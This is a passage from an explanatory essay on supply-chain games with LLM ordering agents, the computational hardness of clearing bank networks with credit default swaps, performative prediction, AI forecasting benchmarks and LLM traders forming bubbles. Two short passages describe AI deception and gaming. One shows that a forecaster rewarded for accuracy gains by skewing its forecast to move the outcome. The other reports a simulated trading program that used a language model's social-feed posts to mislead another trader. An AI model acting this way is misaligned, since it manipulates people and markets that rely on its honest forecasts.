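In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (November 2026), Joo, Cheon and Lee tested newer models on a version of the game in which an importer replaces the distributor and depends on a port. On day 11, all the agents learn that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, the forecast changes to either 70 or 30 percent. These probabilities are accurate. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer can build up stock in time only by ordering on day 11 or 12.

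The researchers compared the agents with a fixed rule that restores each station's stock to a target. If only the importer raised its target, by half the expected shortage, the warning reduced the chain's average cost by about 1 percent. If every station raised its target by the full expected shortage, the warning increased the cost by nearly 10 percent, because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock just before the port might close.

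Most of the AI agents made a similar mistake. The table shows how many extra units each chain ordered from day 11 to day 15 in the runs where the forecast rose to 70 percent, and how much the warning changed the chain's average cost over all outcomes. The chains placed most of these extra orders before the forecast rose. The fixed rule in the table raises only the importer's target, by the full expected shortage.

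| Chain | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered | Change in cost from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 593 | 14 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 13 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33 | +169 |

An accurate warning can't hurt an ideal decision maker, which can always ignore it. These agents did worse with the warning on average, even in the runs where the port did close. The increases for Opus and Sonnet are clear, because their chains did worse with it on all ten demand patterns tested. The smaller increases for Terra and Sol could be chance.

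Opus ordered the most extra stock, but Sonnet lost the most money. Sonnet's importer kept placing large orders while the port was closed, and its wholesaler kept taking the importer's remaining stock. Sonnet also took the least account of its supply line, the stock already on order. Its importer counted about 27 percent of that stock, while Sterman's players averaged 34 percent and the other three models counted between 47 and 90 percent. Sonnet's retailer and factory ordered more when more stock was already on the way.

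In normal weather, none of the four models produced a bullwhip effect. Their orders varied less than customer demand at every station, but the fixed rule cost less than any of them. Joo and colleagues ran the models with low reasoning effort and a single set of instructions, so they might handle a warning better with higher effort or a clearer statement of their total stock on order.

### What four stations leave out

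In the Beer Game, capable people can lose control of a system with four parts and almost no uncertainty because each reacts separately to delayed results. Most of the damage is avoidable. Players can prevent much of it by keeping track of the orders they have placed, and sharing demand data usually helps further. Neither step requires them to predict what customers will do.

Real supply networks are harder to repair than the game's, partly because they have millions of firms. The game has one product, one supplier for each station and a factory that can brew any amount, while a real manager may have to choose between suppliers or find that a missing part has stopped an assembly line. Prices in the game never change, and customers wait for their beer during a shortage instead of going to a competitor.

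The players also belong to one team, whereas separate companies may refuse to share their sales data. When goods are scarce, companies also have a reason to exaggerate their orders to get a larger share. Even if a controller collected all their orders, the data would then overstate demand. Clark and Scarf's controller doesn't face this problem because it runs every station.

Sterman doubts that individual managers in real firms forget what they have ordered. He thinks the neglected supply line is more often spread among competitors who don't know one another's plans. In commercial construction, for example, many developers may see the same shortage of offices and start building at once. Each developer knows about its own building but doesn't learn of the others until they all open, perhaps years later, in a market that needed only a few.

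## Bank networks: when complete data do not settle who defaults

Better information would help Sterman's property developers, and it helped many players of the Beer Game. But a bank regulator could know every bank's assets and contracts and still not know which banks will fail. In some networks the calculation would take too long, and in others the contracts are consistent with several outcomes.

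### Clearing a web of debts

When a bank can't pay all its debts, its creditors receive less than they are owed, and some of them may then be unable to pay their own creditors. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) turned this into a precise question, which economists call the clearing problem: given what every bank holds and owes, what share of its debts can each one pay? That share is the bank's recovery rate. A bank must pay in full if it can. Otherwise it is in default and divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them.

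The problem is circular, because what a bank can pay depends on what it receives. Suppose bank A has 2 in cash and owes 10 to bank B. B has 1 in cash and owes 6 to A and 4 to outsiders. If both default, their recovery rates a and b satisfy

a = (2 + 6b)/10 and b = (1 + 10a)/10

The solution is a = 0.65 and b = 0.75. A receives 4.5 from B, adds its own 2, and pays B 6.5. B then has 7.5, of which 4.5 goes to A and 3 to outsiders. B could have paid everyone if A had paid in full, so B's default is contagion, the spread of losses from one bank to others through the links between them.

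These equations hold only for banks that default, so with many banks one must first find out which ones do. Eisenberg and Noe's method starts by assuming that nobody defaults. A would then have 8 to cover debts of 10, so A defaults, while B would have 11 and could pay. But if A pays only 8, B has 9 to cover debts of 10, so B defaults too. With both banks in default, the equations give 65 and 75 percent. Once the method finds that a bank defaults, later rounds never reverse this, because further defaults never make another bank richer. A network of n banks therefore takes at most about n rounds, and each round only requires solving linear equations.

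Computer scientists say such a problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the work grows with the cube of the number of banks, doubling the number of banks multiplies the work by eight.

Under mild conditions only one set of payments is consistent, but even plain debts can allow several. If two banks owe each other 1 and have nothing else, both can pay in full, both can pay nothing, or both can pay the same fraction. Researchers already knew how to compute the highest consistent payments in polynomial time, and Besting, Hoefer and Huth (2026), in *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks*, showed how to do the same for the lowest. They doubt that any authority could impose the highest payments across national borders in a crisis. If each bank passes on only money it has already received,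 payments rise only to the lowest consistent level.

### Two banks that bet on each other

A credit default swap is a contract that pays its holder in proportion to the shortfall if a third party fails to pay its debts. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, an auction valued its bonds at about 8.6 cents on the dollar. Firms that had sold swaps on Lehman therefore owed about 91.4 cents for every dollar they had insured.

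Swaps also brought down the insurer AIG, which had sold them on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017) write in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* that Lehman and AIG were among the most important firms in the swap market, both as traders and as firms that others bought swaps on. They add that, according to conventional wisdom, the two had also traded many swaps on each other. But AIG's heaviest losses on swaps came from mortgage securities, so its rescue isn't evidence that swaps between banks caused the crisis.

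Schuldenzucker and colleagues studied what happens to the clearing problem when banks hold swaps on one another. Suppose banks U and V each owe 1 to outsiders and have no cash. U's only asset is a swap that pays twice V's shortfall, and V's only asset is a swap that pays twice U's shortfall. The firm that sold both swaps can pay whatever happens. The recovery rates u and v must then satisfy

u = min(1, 2(1 − v)) and v = min(1, 2(1 − u))

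Three outcomes do.

| U pays | V pays | U's swap brings in | V's swap brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A regulator with complete data and unlimited computing power could list these outcomes but could not tell from the contracts which one will happen. That may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which a court takes the cases. If the court starts with V while U still counts as solvent, V's swap pays nothing, so V fails and U survives. If it starts with U, U fails and V survives. The third outcome is fragile because a small change in either bank's rate grows. Setting V's rate at 66 percent instead of two thirds gives U a rate of 68 percent, which lowers V's to 64 percent. Repeating the calculation widens the gap until U pays everything and V pays nothing.

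A network may also have no consistent outcome. Suppose bankruptcy destroys half of a failed bank's assets, and three banks like U and V form a ring in which each holds a swap on the next. A failed bank now pays less than half its debt, so a swap that pays twice that bank's shortfall is enough to save the holder. Each bank therefore survives exactly when the next one fails. Survivors and failures would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three banks. In the lecture slides *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, the economist Stiglitz also warns that there may be no solution or several, and gives the untangling of mass bankruptcies in East Asia as a real example.

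### Two kinds of hard problem

A computer can easily handle U and V. In larger networks, even finding one consistent outcome can be computationally hard, a property computer scientists define by comparing problems with one another.

The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly confirm a "yes" if shown the right evidence. An example is whether any setting of a circuit's switches turns on its light. Testing one setting is quick, but 300 switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

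Every problem in the class PPAD has an answer, but finding it can be hard. Imagine a huge building in which one-way corridors join the rooms, with at most one corridor into each room and at most one out. A visitor starts in a room that has a way out but no way in. The route can never return to an earlier room, so it must end somewhere, but it may pass through more rooms than anyone could visit. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as finding the end of any such route. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone, is another PPAD-complete problem.

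Schuldenzucker and colleagues proved the following about networks with swaps.

- If bankruptcy has costs, deciding whether a consistent outcome exists is NP-complete.
- If it has no costs, a consistent outcome always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, even if small errors are acceptable.
- Asking only who defaults doesn't make the problem easier. Deciding whether a given bank defaults in at least one consistent outcome is NP-complete, and finding a consistent list of defaulting banks is PPAD-complete when bankruptcy has no costs.

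They allowed small errors because exact recovery rates can be irrational numbers, which no computer can write out in full. Finding exact answers appears to be even harder. Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby proved in *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* (2024) that deciding exactly whether a given bank can avoid default is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers.

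### A circuit made of banks

The proofs work by building logic circuits out of banks. Let a recovery rate of 1 stand for "on" and a rate of 0 for "off". If bank V owes 1 and its only asset is a swap that pays c times U's shortfall, then

v = min(1, c(1 − u))

With c = 1, V is on exactly when U is off. Another bank owes 1 and holds two swaps, one on bank X and one on bank Y, each paying twice that bank's shortfall. It fails only if X and Y both pay in full. This makes it a NAND gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

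The circuit also needs inputs. A pair of banks like U and V can serve as a switch if one of the two swaps pays only the shortfall rather than twice the shortfall. This removes the outcome in which both banks pay two thirds, so one bank must pay everything and the other nothing.

Small errors could build up along a chain of gates, so Schuldenzucker and colleagues add pairs of banks that turn high rates into 1 and low rates into 0. The first bank in a pair holds a swap that pays 5/3 of the incoming bank's shortfall, and the second holds one that pays three times the first bank's shortfall. If the incoming rate is 0.8, the first bank can pay only a third of its debt. The second then receives 2 and pays in full, so its rate is 1. If the incoming rate is 0.2, the second bank's rate is 0.

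If 300 of these switches are connected through NAND gates to one last bank, each of their 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings gives a consistent outcome for the whole network. To find out whether the last bank can default, a regulator has to determine whether any setting turns the circuit's output off. A method that could always determine this quickly would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. To show that it is hard to tell whether any consistent outcome exists, the researchers attach a small network that, like the ring of three banks, has no consistent outcome unless the last bank pays in full. Their PPAD result uses gates that add, subtract and compare recovery rates, in circuits that can contain loops.

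### Swaps without the debt

These circuits work only because some banks gain when others fail. A bank can gain if it holds a naked swap, a swap on a borrower it has not lent a matching amount to. A lender who has lent 1 to bank X and holds an ordinary swap for 1 on X has a covered swap. If X's recovery rate is x, the loan pays x and the swap pays 1 − x, so the lender receives 1 whatever happens to X.

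If every swap is covered, one bank's default never helps another, and a simple method works again. It starts by assuming that everyone pays in full, then repeatedly recalculates all the rates, which can only fall. In a network of 100 banks, it takes at most 10,000 rounds before another round would change no rate by more than one percentage point.

Naked swaps appear to be common. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite Eric Dinallo, a former insurance superintendent of New York State, who estimated that 80 percent of outstanding swaps were speculative. They report that the market for swaps on financial firms was as large as $5 trillion in the years after the 2008 crisis and had shrunk to about $900 billion by 2018.

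The clearing problem is just as hard when there is no risk that a seller of swaps will fail. Every seller in the circuits can pay, so a central bank guarantee on every contract would not make the problem easier.

### How much approximation helps

A regulator might accept an approximate answer, which usually means that each bank's stated rate must be within some error of what that bank could pay if all the other stated rates were right. Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023), in *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives*, proved that finding such rates is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, for errors up to about 0.048. Dohn and colleagues proved hardness for errors up to 0.101 under a slightly stricter definition. Čertík (2026), in *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, has now settled how hard the problem is for most errors.

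| Type of network | PPAD-hard for errors below | Polynomial time for errors above |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.2530 | 0.2834 |
| All sellers of swaps certain to pay | 0.1577 | 0.1716 |

It is not known whether the problem is hard or easy when the allowed error falls between these thresholds. At 0.5 or above it is trivial, because one can answer that every bank not certain to be solvent pays half of what it owes.

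Čertík's method for larger errors gives each bank a range of possible rates and narrows the ranges until it can settle on one rate for each bank. But the errors it allows are too large for most purposes. With an error of 0.28, a bank that will pay in full could appear to pay only 72 percent. The stated rates may also be far from every real outcome. With an allowed error of 0.2, a regulator may state that U pays 80 percent and V pays 40 percent, although V pays nothing, two thirds or everything in the three consistent outcomes.

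Under Dohn and colleagues' stricter definition, a bank must also pay in full if its assets exceed its debts by a set margin, which is 10 percent for an error of 0.1. Čertík proved that this version is PPAD-hard for every error below 1. The problem can be hard even when each bank has few contracts. In a simple type of network where every bank owes 1 and all swaps are the same size, it is easy if each bank holds one swap, but already hard for errors below one ninth if banks may hold two.

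### Searching for the worst shock

Regulators often want to know which shock of a given size would do the most damage. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2018) studies this question in a model where banks own shares in one another but hold no swaps. When a bank's value falls below a critical level, it suddenly loses more value, perhaps because customers lose confidence in it.

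The regulator can easily calculate which banks fail if it knows which assets have fallen in price and by how much. But if it knows only how far prices might fall in total, finding the largest possible number of failures is NP-hard, even if it knows every shareholding and no bank indirectly owns part of itself.

The proof uses networks with two groups of banks. Suppose one group has 100 banks, each of which owns a single asset and fails if that asset's price falls slightly. A shock lowers prices by a total amount that is enough to make ten of these banks fail. Each bank in the other group owns shares in some of the 100 and fails if enough of those fail. The shock does the most damage if it hits ten banks that have as many shareholders in common as possible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten banks out of 100, and no known method always finds the worst choice without an enormous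 search. The search for dangerous pairs of firms in Ecuador was difficult for a similar reason.

Hemenway and Khanna point out that their result concerns what could happen, not how probable it is. The worst shock may be extremely unlikely. A regulator can estimate the typical damage by simulating many random shocks, but the simulations may miss the rare combination that would cause a collapse.

### Small errors in the records

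Real records also contain mistakes. If the regulator's records show B with 2 in cash instead of 1, the equations predict that B will pay in full and A will pay 80 percent, so an error of 1 makes a failing bank look solvent. The error has such a large effect because most of what B pays goes to A, and A sends it back to B.

Loops of ownership can magnify errors even more. Suppose bank Q owns the network's only outside asset, worth 100. Bank P owns 94 percent of Q, Q owns 95 percent of P, and a third bank owns 1 percent of Q. Q's total value is then

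100 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.94) ≈ 935

because the two banks' stakes in each other count the same asset over and over. The third bank's 1 percent stake is worth about 9.3, or more than 9 percent of all the real assets in the network. A regulator whose records left out that one small stake would get the third bank's value badly wrong.

In this example, investors outside the network of banks hold only 5 percent of the shares in P and 5 percent of those in Q. Hemenway and Khanna proved that a change in shareholdings can then have at most 20 times its usual effect on market values, and they constructed networks that reach about half of that limit. This magnification can happen only if a bank indirectly owns part of itself.

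Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the probability of a crisis in *The price of complexity in financial networks* (2016). Their model calculates how likely banks in a network of credit contracts are to default. Small errors in what a regulator knows about the contracts can cause large errors in the estimated probability that the system fails. A regulator may therefore be unable to say even how likely a crisis is.

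### Does the hardness matter in practice?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists many ways around the limits that computationally hard problems place on AI, and several of them apply to banks. Some writers have argued that because so many important problems are computationally hard, even a very intelligent machine could do only slightly better than people.

Hardness proofs usually concern the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, is NP-hard, yet Branwen notes that researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. They have also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest. Real banks don't arrange their contracts to form logic circuits, and stress tests, in which regulators simulate a crisis, typically include only 100 to 150 banks. So finding one consistent outcome for a real network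 may well be practical.

Schuldenzucker and colleagues suggest one reason why real networks might be easy to solve. If traders hold swaps on only a few banks, one can guess those banks' recovery rates, and what remains is an ordinary debt problem. Trying every combination of rates in steps of one percentage point takes about 10,000 easy calculations for two such banks and about 10²⁰ for ten. They leave to future research the question of whether real networks have features that make them easy.

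Branwen also points out that an approximate answer is often nearly as good as an exact one and takes far less computation. For clearing with swaps, approximation doesn't help in the worst case, because Čertík's thresholds show that allowing even quite large errors doesn't make the problem easy. It could still work for typical networks, as long as few banks are close to the line between solvency and default.

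Running much faster than a person, or using far more computers, would matter a great deal for many tasks, but it helps little with a search that grows exponentially. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more on-off choices. A machine that checked a billion billion possibilities a second would need about 40,000 years to try every possible set of failed banks in a network of 100. To do much better, an agent would need better methods. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that robots wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, only to have imperfect rules of thumb that are better than ours. Aaronson's argument succeeds against the claim that hardness stops machines from far outdoing people, because the same limits apply to both.

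But none of these replies helps with U and V, where the arithmetic is easy and three outcomes are still possible. To predict which one will happen, an agent needs to know something that isn't in the contracts, such as how the courts will proceed.

### Changing the contracts

Branwen's list also includes changing the problem, and for banks this may be the strongest reply. A court with authority over both U and V could choose one of the three outcomes and impose it, so it wouldn't need to predict the outcome.

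A government can also prevent defaults by giving money to the right bank. If it gives 2 to A in the first example, A has 4 in cash, receives 6 from B and pays its debt of 10. B can then pay its debts in full too. Without the rescue, A would have left 3.5 unpaid and B 2.5, so spending 2 prevents 6 in unpaid debt. A government that didn't know who owed money to whom could still prevent both defaults by giving each bank enough cash to cover all its debts, but that would cost 17.

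Regulators can also make the system easier to predict by restricting the contracts. Since 2008 they have required many swaps to pass through central counterparties, well-funded firms that stand between buyer and seller. This protects the buyer if the seller fails, but it doesn't stop a bank from gaining when another bank fails. Ioannidis and colleagues proved that clearing remains PPAD-hard even if only well-funded central firms can owe money on swaps. They found a method that gives exact answers for such networks, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of banks. If regulators also banned naked swaps, exact answers could be computed in polynomial time.

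The EU banned naked swaps on government debt during the European debt crisis. That ban doesn't rule out the circuits, which use swaps on banks. A wider ban would, but it would also prevent some genuine insurance. A bank may want a swap on a company it has never lent to because that company's failure would ruin one of the bank's borrowers. And no rule about swaps can stop the losses that spread when troubled banks sell assets quickly and drive down prices.

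## Markets: when a forecast changes the price

Banks that sell in a hurry push prices down, and traders who expect this may sell first, which makes prices fall sooner. A market price depends partly on what people think it will be, whereas the weather doesn't react to a forecast. An agent that publishes price forecasts or trades on them therefore has to work out how people will respond.

### A forecast that moves its target

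A forecast is performative if people change the outcome it predicts by acting on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks the applicant may default. The higher rate makes default more likely.

One equation is enough to show what such reactions can do:

outcome = 10 + b × forecast

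The number b is the strength of the reaction. It is positive if people push the outcome toward the forecast, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to rise, and negative if they push the outcome away from it, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam.

If b is 0.5, the only forecast that comes true is 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If b is −1.5, the only one is 4, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. A forecaster who knows b can calculate the right forecast directly. One who doesn't might publish a guess, see what happens, and use each outcome as the next forecast.

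| Round | Forecast if b = 0.5 | Forecast if b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 16.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 18.13 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 19.06 | 9.06 |
| 6 | 19.53 | −3.59 |

In the first case, the error halves every round. In the second, the forecaster starts only 1 away from the correct forecast, but each correction overshoots and the error grows by half. If the forecaster moved only a fifth of the way toward each outcome, the error would halve every round instead. But if b is above 1, even small corrections toward the outcome lead away from the correct forecast.

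### Whether a correct forecast exists

Two papers from 1954 showed that public predictions about society don't have to defeat themselves, contrary to what some socialscientists had argued. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt mainly with economic forecasts, and a paper by the social scientist Herbert Simon dealt with elections.

Suppose a candidate's share of the vote depends on the share that a trusted pollster predicts. The result can't be lower than a prediction of 0 percent or higher than a prediction of 100 percent. So if the result changes without jumps as the prediction rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal somewhere. For example, a candidate might get 60 percent after a prediction of 50, and lose half a point for every further point predicted, because some supporters stay at home. A prediction of 60 would then produce 55, but a prediction of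 56.7 would come true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many quantities at once, such as all the prices in an economy.

The argument fails if reactions can jump. Suppose a government rescues a bank whenever the published chance of failure reaches 50 percent, and the bank is certain to fail without a rescue. Every forecast is then wrong, because the bank fails after any forecast below 50 percent and survives after any other. In an equivalent example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

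Even when a correct forecast exists, the proofs don't tell anyone how to find it, and there may be several. Suppose savers decide whether to empty their accounts after hearing what share of savers will do so. If the forecast share is f, let the actual share be

3f² − 2f³

Forecasts that 0, 50 or 100 percent of savers will withdraw their money all come true. A forecast of 40 percent leads 35 percent to withdraw, and if the forecaster keeps publishing the latest figure, withdrawals eventually fall to zero. A forecast of 60 percent leads 65 percent to withdraw, and the same updating ends in a full bank run. A forecaster whom everyone trusted could announce either 0 or 100 percent and be right, and so would in effect choose the outcome by publishing the forecast.

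### When retraining settles

Firms that use machine learning often retrain a model on fresh data when its accuracy slips. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles on a stable model, meaning one that fits the outcomes its own forecasts produce as well as any model could. They proved that it does if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The penalty for errors has a minimum upward curvature, γ, and a maximum rate at which its slope can change, β. For a single-number forecast with a squared-error penalty, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the equation above, ε is the absolute value of b. Retraining therefore converges when b is 0.5, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence when b is −1.5.

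The theorem assumes that the same model always causes the same reaction. In practice, people stop listening to a forecaster who keeps getting things wrong. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes work that allows for this loss of trust and still proves convergence, under a separate limit on how strongly people react.

A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. Suppose the chance that a coin lands heads is

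0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

A forecast of 75 percent matches the true chance it produces, so retraining would stop there. A forecast of 83 percent raises the true chance to only about 77 percent, which makes the forecast about 6 points too high. Yet its expected squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the outcome has become more predictable. Rewarding an agent for accuracy can therefore give it a reason to influence what it forecasts. A forecaster that cared only about this score and understood its own influence would publish 83 percent rather than 75.

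### Forecasts that nobody acts on

A secret forecast can't provoke a reaction, but its owner has to trade to profit from it. Suppose a fund alone knows that a share priced at $100 will soon be worth $110, and every million shares it buys raises the price by $1. If it pays the new price for all of them, its best choice is to buy five million, for a profit of $25 million. A fund with ten times as much money could not make ten times that profit. The purchase also raises the price to $105, so everyone can see half of the expected rise.

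Forecasting tournaments come close to the case where b is zero, because the forecasted events mostly don't depend on the forecasts. AI systems have improved quickly at these tournaments. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional human forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects the earlier results.

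| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions about events that resolved between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots scored 3.5 points better than the professionals on numerical questions, 2.5 points worse on yes-or-no questions and 5 points worse on multiple-choice questions, though each group of questions was small. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Many bots used models such as GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones.

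ForecastBench, another test, has two types of question. Dataset questions are about how a published series, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will change. Market questions come from prediction platforms, some of which let people bet on events. Forecasters see the current price when they answer market questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. A system from Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

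The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Another of its posts, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that the questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons.

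The market price is harder to beat than the superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were given. After Dominus allowed for the luck that so many tests would produce, none clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. It may still be possible to beat the price, but anyone who could do so reliably would have a reason to bet, and their bets would move the price toward their forecast until little of the advantage was left.

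These tournaments are good evidence that AI can match experts on questions about the next few months. They don't test what happens when many people trade on an AI's forecasts.

### Several forecasters at once

In a market, each forecaster also has to allow for the others. Suppose two forecasters influence the same outcome:

outcome = 10 − 0.7 × first forecast − 0.7 × second forecast

If only one of them published, repeated correction would work, because 0.7 is less than 1. If both simultaneously publish the latest outcome as their next forecast, their reactions add up to −1.4 and the errors grow without limit. If they take turns, the errors die away. So two forecasting systems can each pass a safety test alone and still destabilise a market together, and whether they do can depend on when they publish.

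Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, watched AI models forecast in a small artificial market, which the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues had originally designed for people. Six traders repeatedly predict the price of a share that pays an average dividend of 3 per period, while cash earns 5 percent interest. The price is

(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

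The share is worth 60, because 5 percent of 60 is 3. In the first equation, b is about 0.95. If everyone expected the last price to continue, any gap between the price and 60 would shrink by about 5 percent per period. But traders who see a price rise tend to predict a further rise, and these predictions push the price up. Traders earn more for more accurate forecasts, and no forecast can exceed 1,000.

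The researchers counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

| Traders | Markets run | Share with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 6 | 83% |
| Six copies of Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% |
| Six copies of Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% |
| Six copies of GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% |
| Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% |
| Six different models | 50 | 52% |

Of the 15 models tested, five produced bubbles, and three stayed at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles but made biased forecasts. The bubbles came mostly from models of middling ability, which could extrapolate a trend but were less likely to work out what the share was worth.

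The mixed market was the hardest to predict. Only two of its six models produced bubbles on their own, yet about half of its runs had a bubble, and some bubbles began after 25 calm periods. The runs had the same traders and rules and differed only in the randomness of the models' answers.

Saxena and colleagues then put a single Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini began by forecasting 60, which is correct if everyone else forecasts 60 too. This was badly wrong among five trend-followers, so Gemini started predicting what the others would predict. It earned 536 points per period, out of a possible 1,300, while the Qwen traders earned 388. Gemini's better model of the other traders increased its earnings but made the market less stable, with bubbles forming and bursting faster than in a market of six Qwens. GPT-5 Mini, in the same position, followed the trend more cautiously.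 It earned only 320, but bubbles took longer to form.

Gemini's explanations sometimes included the price formula, which it had not been given and had probably learned from published accounts of the original experiment. A trader in a new market might not have this advantage.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) also found that, in a market with actual buying and selling, language models expected recent returns to continue and that this led to bubbles. The bubbles shrank when instructions discouraged such habits and grew when instructions encouraged them. A regulator could in principle require instructions that discourage these habits, but a trading firm would have a reason to drop them if following the trend paid better.

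An AI trader might also publish forecasts to move the price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader that followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent.

### Forced sales

A price change can also lead to further changes in the same direction when nobody is forecasting anything. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million and borrowed $80 million to buy them, so its own capital is $20 million. Its lenders don't allow it to hold shares worth more than five times its capital.

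The price falls 5 percent. The shares are now worth $95 million and the fund's capital is $15 million, so it may hold only $75 million of shares and must sell $20 million. What happens next depends on how far the sale moves the price. In this example, each million dollars of sales lowers the price by 0.1 percent in a deep market and 0.6 percent in a thin one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each sale goes through before the price moves.

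| | Deep market: shares sold | Capital left | Thin market: shares sold | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | $20.0m | $13.5m | $20m | $6m |
| Second sale | $6.0m | $13.1m | $36m | none |
| Third sale | $1.6m | $13.0m | – | – |

Both markets start with the same 5 percent fall. In the deep market, each dollar of sales forces about 30 cents of further sales, so the spiral soon fades. In the thin market, the first round of sales forces a second that is 1.8 times as large, and the fund is bankrupt.

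Unlike defaults, which spread through contracts, this loop can connect firms that owe each other nothing if they own the same shares. In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within days, while the stock market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold in a hurry and hurt others with similar holdings. To predict such a spiral, a fund has to know what its rivals own and how much they have borrowed, which they have good reason to keep secret.

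### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below the previous day's close. Most of the final plunge happened within a few minutes, and prices recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The official account is in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a set of documents that the CFTC, the US futures regulator, produced with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

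Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled traders, and buyers were becoming scarce. Then an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. In a large sale within the previous 12 months, the firm had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using methods that accounted for price and time.

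High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared. The program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, and its own sales helped make that measure unreliable.

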